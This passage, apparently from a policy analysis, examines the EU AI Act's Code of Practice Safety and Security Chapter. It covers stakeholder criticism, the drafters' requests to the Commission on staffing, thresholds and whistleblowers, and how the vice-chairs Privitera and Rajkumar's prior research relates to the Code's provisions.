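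Providers also objected to compulsory outside assessment, which was Working Group 4's subject but affects the decision to release a model. They argued that there were still too few qualified assessors and feared that the rule would amount to prior approval. Other stakeholders wanted mandatory external testing. The drafters compromised by limiting the requirement to certain cases, letting companies explain why they could not find an assessor, and confirming that companies could disagree with an assessor's recommendations. The final text is closer to what the other stakeholders wanted, because it requires external evaluation unless a company has a reason to skip it.

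The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, complained that the safeguards in the third draft were "considerably diluted from the first draft", and that the range of risks in scope had narrowed. This is less true of Working Group 3's part. The third draft set a minimum security level of SL3, where the first had set none, and it dropped the cost-benefit route. The criticism fits the final security text better, because that text lets companies define their own security goal and includes an exemption. The drafters did not answer the institute directly. In their statement on the final text, they acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but called the Chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure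 their most advanced models.

How much the Code adds to a company's work depends partly on what the company was already doing. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft's safety and security section with what leading AI companies had voluntarily promised or done. For each Measure in all 16 Commitments, they collected relevant passages from the companies' public documents. A company that had already published a similar promise would find it harder to argue that the Measure is unworkable. But public documents are weak evidence of what happens inside a company, especially on security, where firms have good reason to withhold details. The study came out on 11 July 2025, the day after the final Code, but because it used the third draft, the security Commitment it examined still contained the SL3 minimum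 that the drafters had just removed.

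## What have the two said in public, and does it match the Code?

Neither Privitera nor Rajkumar has published much alone, but what they have co-signed mostly fits the Code. They issued their fullest public statement in July 2025 with the seven other chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the Safety and Security Chapter. Privitera has urged Germany to recruit AI experts quickly, and Rajkumar's co-written research on AI agents closely resembles one of the Code's examples of a safety mitigation. However, other drafters shared these views, and some co-wrote the same papers.

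### What the drafters asked of the Commission

The nine drafters published their statement with the European Commission's final text. They wrote that the Code was only part of what the EU needed, and set out what the Commission still had to do.

They wanted the number of companies with systemic risk obligations to stay small. They had written the Chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and said they had repeatedly told the AI Office so. They based this on the Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But the Act also presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, which might soon include many weaker models. Only a handful of models exceeded that threshold when the Act passed, and the drafters cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years.

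They suggested that the Commission could update the threshold, look into thresholds based on capability, or give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption. It could also announce that it would enforce the obligations only for risks specific to frontier models. The estimates count models, and one company can train many, so hundreds of models could come from far fewer providers. Still, a small company whose model is well behind the best would have to follow rules written for OpenAI and Google. The Code lets small companies write shorter reports, but they still have to assess and mitigate the same risks.

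More models would also mean more reports for the AI Office to read. The drafters wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, figures they took from a group of AI experts. They also wanted the Commission to recruit more like UK AISI. According to the statement, UK AISI had its own head-hunters, who approached leading researchers directly and travelled to California to meet them. It also paid technical staff far more than governments usually do and hired them much faster. This had brought in experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

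The institute's own figures support some of this. It had more than 30 technical researchers by the spring of 2024 and was planning an office in San Francisco, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). In an earlier report, the AI Safety Institute said its "core KPI" was the team's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which had risen from 150 to 168 between November and January. That KPI measures the experience of the people who joined and is not a good guide to the quality of their work.

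The British model has limits too. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes the "Class Approvals" pilot, which let the institute hire faster while keeping interviews and oversight. But security clearance can stop experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. If the AI Office wanted such people to work on secret material, higher pay and faster hiring would not solve that problem either.

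The drafters also asked for a foresight unit. They thought the AI Office's staff were exceptional but too few, and that constant urgent deadlines had left nobody with the job of watching the frontier of AI development. The Code makes this gap more serious because signatories have to estimate when their models will reach new capability tiers, and the Office can hardly judge those estimates without forecasts of its own.

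They proposed reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, so that providers would know when to expect changes. Independent experts would contribute, but the process could be lighter than the original drafting, which took nine months. Emergency updates could take effect immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases". Between reviews, the AI Office would publish guidance on how to comply as the technology changed.

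The drafters wanted the AI Office to have a dedicated channel for whistleblowers because they thought existing legal protections were too limited. Whistleblowers would be able to report anonymously and would have the same rights as under the member states' channels, including deadlines for a response and clear rules on trade secrets. The Code could not create such rights because it consists of promises by companies.

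Finally, they wanted the Office to do more abroad. Companies' reports would give it information about risk management that no other authority had, and the drafters thought it should use this information to work closely with other governments, while protecting trade secrets and security.

### What had come of the requests by December 2026

The Commission was furthest from meeting the staffing request. Its AI safety unit had about 40 people in September 2026, more than a year after the drafters asked for 100. The presumption at 10^25 operations was also still in place.

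It is too early to tell whether the request for regular reviews will be met, because a two-year cycle would put the first in July 2027. It is less clear how far the Commission has gone on the whistleblower channel, the foresight unit and recruitment. Signatories have been discussing forecasts in the Commission's taskforce, but the drafters wanted the AI Office to have its own forecasters.

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, presented the Code at India's AI summit in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026). This is weak evidence that the request has been met, since Benifei does not work for the AI Office and a conference session is much less than the cooperation between authorities that the drafters had in mind.

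### Privitera on recruiting experts

Three weeks after the Commission named him vice-chair, Privitera published an opinion piece, *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*, with Anton Leicht, his colleague at KIRA (Privitera and Leicht, 2024). They praised countries that had set up AI security authorities quickly and without much bureaucracy, recruited top technical talent and consulted experts from industry and science. They saw "far too little of this determination" in Germany, and thought the country urgently needed it to implement the AI Act in a way that would last.

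Nine months later, the drafters made much the same case about the Commission in a statement. KIRA also argued much the same in its campaign for a German institute, though Privitera did not sign the campaign's main article.

The praise of UK AISI could have come from Rajkumar, who helped set it up, but also from Privitera, whose article shows that he already admired that way of hiring, or from Alexander Zacherl, a vice-chair of Working Group 2. Zacherl was "very early" at the institute, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Details such as the trips to California probably came from someone who knew the institute from the inside, who could be either Rajkumar or Zacherl.

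### The Safety Report and the outcome-based rule

Privitera was a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, which is a better guide to his subject than his journalism. The report found in January 2025 that developers had made progress in training models to behave safely, but that no existing method could reliably prevent harmful outputs. A later update covered the safeguards that researchers and companies had developed and the vulnerabilities that remained, according to the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), whose head contributed to the update.

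This finding fits the Code drafters' stated reason for not making any particular safety mitigation compulsory, which was that few techniques are known to work. It also fits the final text's requirement that mitigations withstand attempts to get around them. But the finding doesn't necessarily lead to an outcome-based rule. If every safeguard is unreliable, the drafters could just as well have required companies to use several specific safeguards at once, so that one catches what another misses.

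The finding is also not Privitera's own, because specialist sections can have separate authors. For example, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote the 2026 edition's section on technical safeguards, according to CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026).

Bengio's influence is the obvious rival explanation, since he chaired both the Report and Working Group 3. He and Privitera had been exchanging ideas since at least December 2023, when Bengio thanked Privitera and twelve others for feedback on his evidence to a US Senate forum on AI risk (*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). The timing doesn't show whose influence it was either, because the outcome-based approach appeared in the second draft a month before the first full Report came out, while both men were working on both texts. Respondents to the first draft had also asked which safety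 mitigations the Code would require, so the drafters would have had to take a position whatever the Report concluded.

### Rajkumar on AI agents

Rajkumar's views appear mostly in papers with several authors. The closest match with the Code is *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from January 2025, a month after the second draft, with Rajkumar as fourth author. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* argues that making each agent safer is not enough, because agents will deal with each other, with companies and with the public. It compares this to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driver training. It proposes shared systems outside the agents to link an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for them, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and repair harm.

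Their examples include IDs for agents, protocols for communication between agents, and systems for reporting incidents. None of the six safety mitigations in the second draft covered agents. The final text includes an example on "safe ecosystems of AI agents" that names model identifications, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring tools. Three of the paper's nine proposals have a close counterpart in that line of the Code.

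However, Chan and his co-authors wanted to identify each instance of an agent, because two people can use the same model for very different purposes. The Code refers to identifying models, which would not tell those two users apart. It also leaves out two of the paper's more practical ideas: oversight layers, which let a person step in while an agent is working, and rollbacks, which undo what it has done. Chan's team pointed out that these are useful immediately, even if few companies adopt them, whereas an ID is useful only if others recognise it. If the drafters were working from the paper, it is odd that they named the proposals a single provider would find hardest to make work alone.

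Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of Working Group 4, was one of the paper's three senior authors, so he could just as easily have suggested the example. It may also have come from comments on the drafts. Companies were already selling agents by early 2025, and the paper cites OpenAI's Operator, which can shop online for its user.

On one point, the Code suggests techniques that Rajkumar's papers treat as limited. Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release, gives watermarks and metadata as examples of ways to track a model's inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues warned that people can strip metadata and may be able to remove watermarks. The earlier *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had proposed agent identifiers as a broader alternative to watermarks, since they would also cover an agent's use of outside tools and services. The mismatch is small because the Code does not require watermarks,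 and monitoring is part of risk assessment, which was Working Group 2's subject.

### "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance"

Four of the Code's drafters (Bengio, Rajkumar, Anderljung and Anka Reuel) had worked on the same 33-author paper before the Commission appointed them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists technical questions that researchers need to answer before governments can regulate AI well. It argues that policymakers often lack the information to choose between rules, and that the tools for carrying out those rules often do not exist yet.

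Their list covers much of Working Group 3's subject, including preventing the theft of models, detecting attacks on them, and building models that resist harmful modification. The Code asks companies for all of this. For instance, a safety mitigation has to be "sufficiently robust" against someone who retrains a model to remove its safeguards. In 2024 the authors regarded that as an unsolved problem, so a company could sign the Code in good faith and find that no known technique is good enough. It would then have to hold the model back, or at least not let anyone download it, unless it could persuade the AI Office that a weaker safeguard was sufficient. Much therefore depends on the word "sufficiently", which the Code does not define.

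The paper also warns that giving outsiders broad access to AI systems can conflict with keeping those systems secure. The Code's drafters faced this conflict. Under the final text, independent evaluators get access to a company's most capable released model and, in most cases, to a version with the fewest safety mitigations. That version would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the company can choose different evaluators and stricter security for it.

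However, the paper is weak evidence of what Rajkumar thinks. According to a note on its first page, only the lead authors, one of whom was Reuel, necessarily endorse all of it. Reuel and colleagues also avoided taking a position on whether the policies they discussed were desirable. Rajkumar evidently thought these problems were worth solving, but so did Bengio and the two vice-chairs of Working Group 4.

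### Rajkumar's government work and the Seoul commitments

The second draft drew on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made voluntarily at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to define when a model's risks would be intolerable. Britain co-hosted the summit with South Korea, and Rajkumar was still an adviser to the British technology secretary at the time. He would have known the commitments well and might have wanted to build on them as vice-chair.

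But the drafters did not need Rajkumar to tell them about the Seoul commitments. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it helps to draw up codes of practice, and the commitments were an obvious one to consider. They were also useful in negotiations, because a company that had already promised a safety framework could hardly object in principle to having one in the Code. Rajkumar's biographies say he helped to create the first summit, at Bletchley, but don't mention any part in the commitments made at the second, in Seoul.
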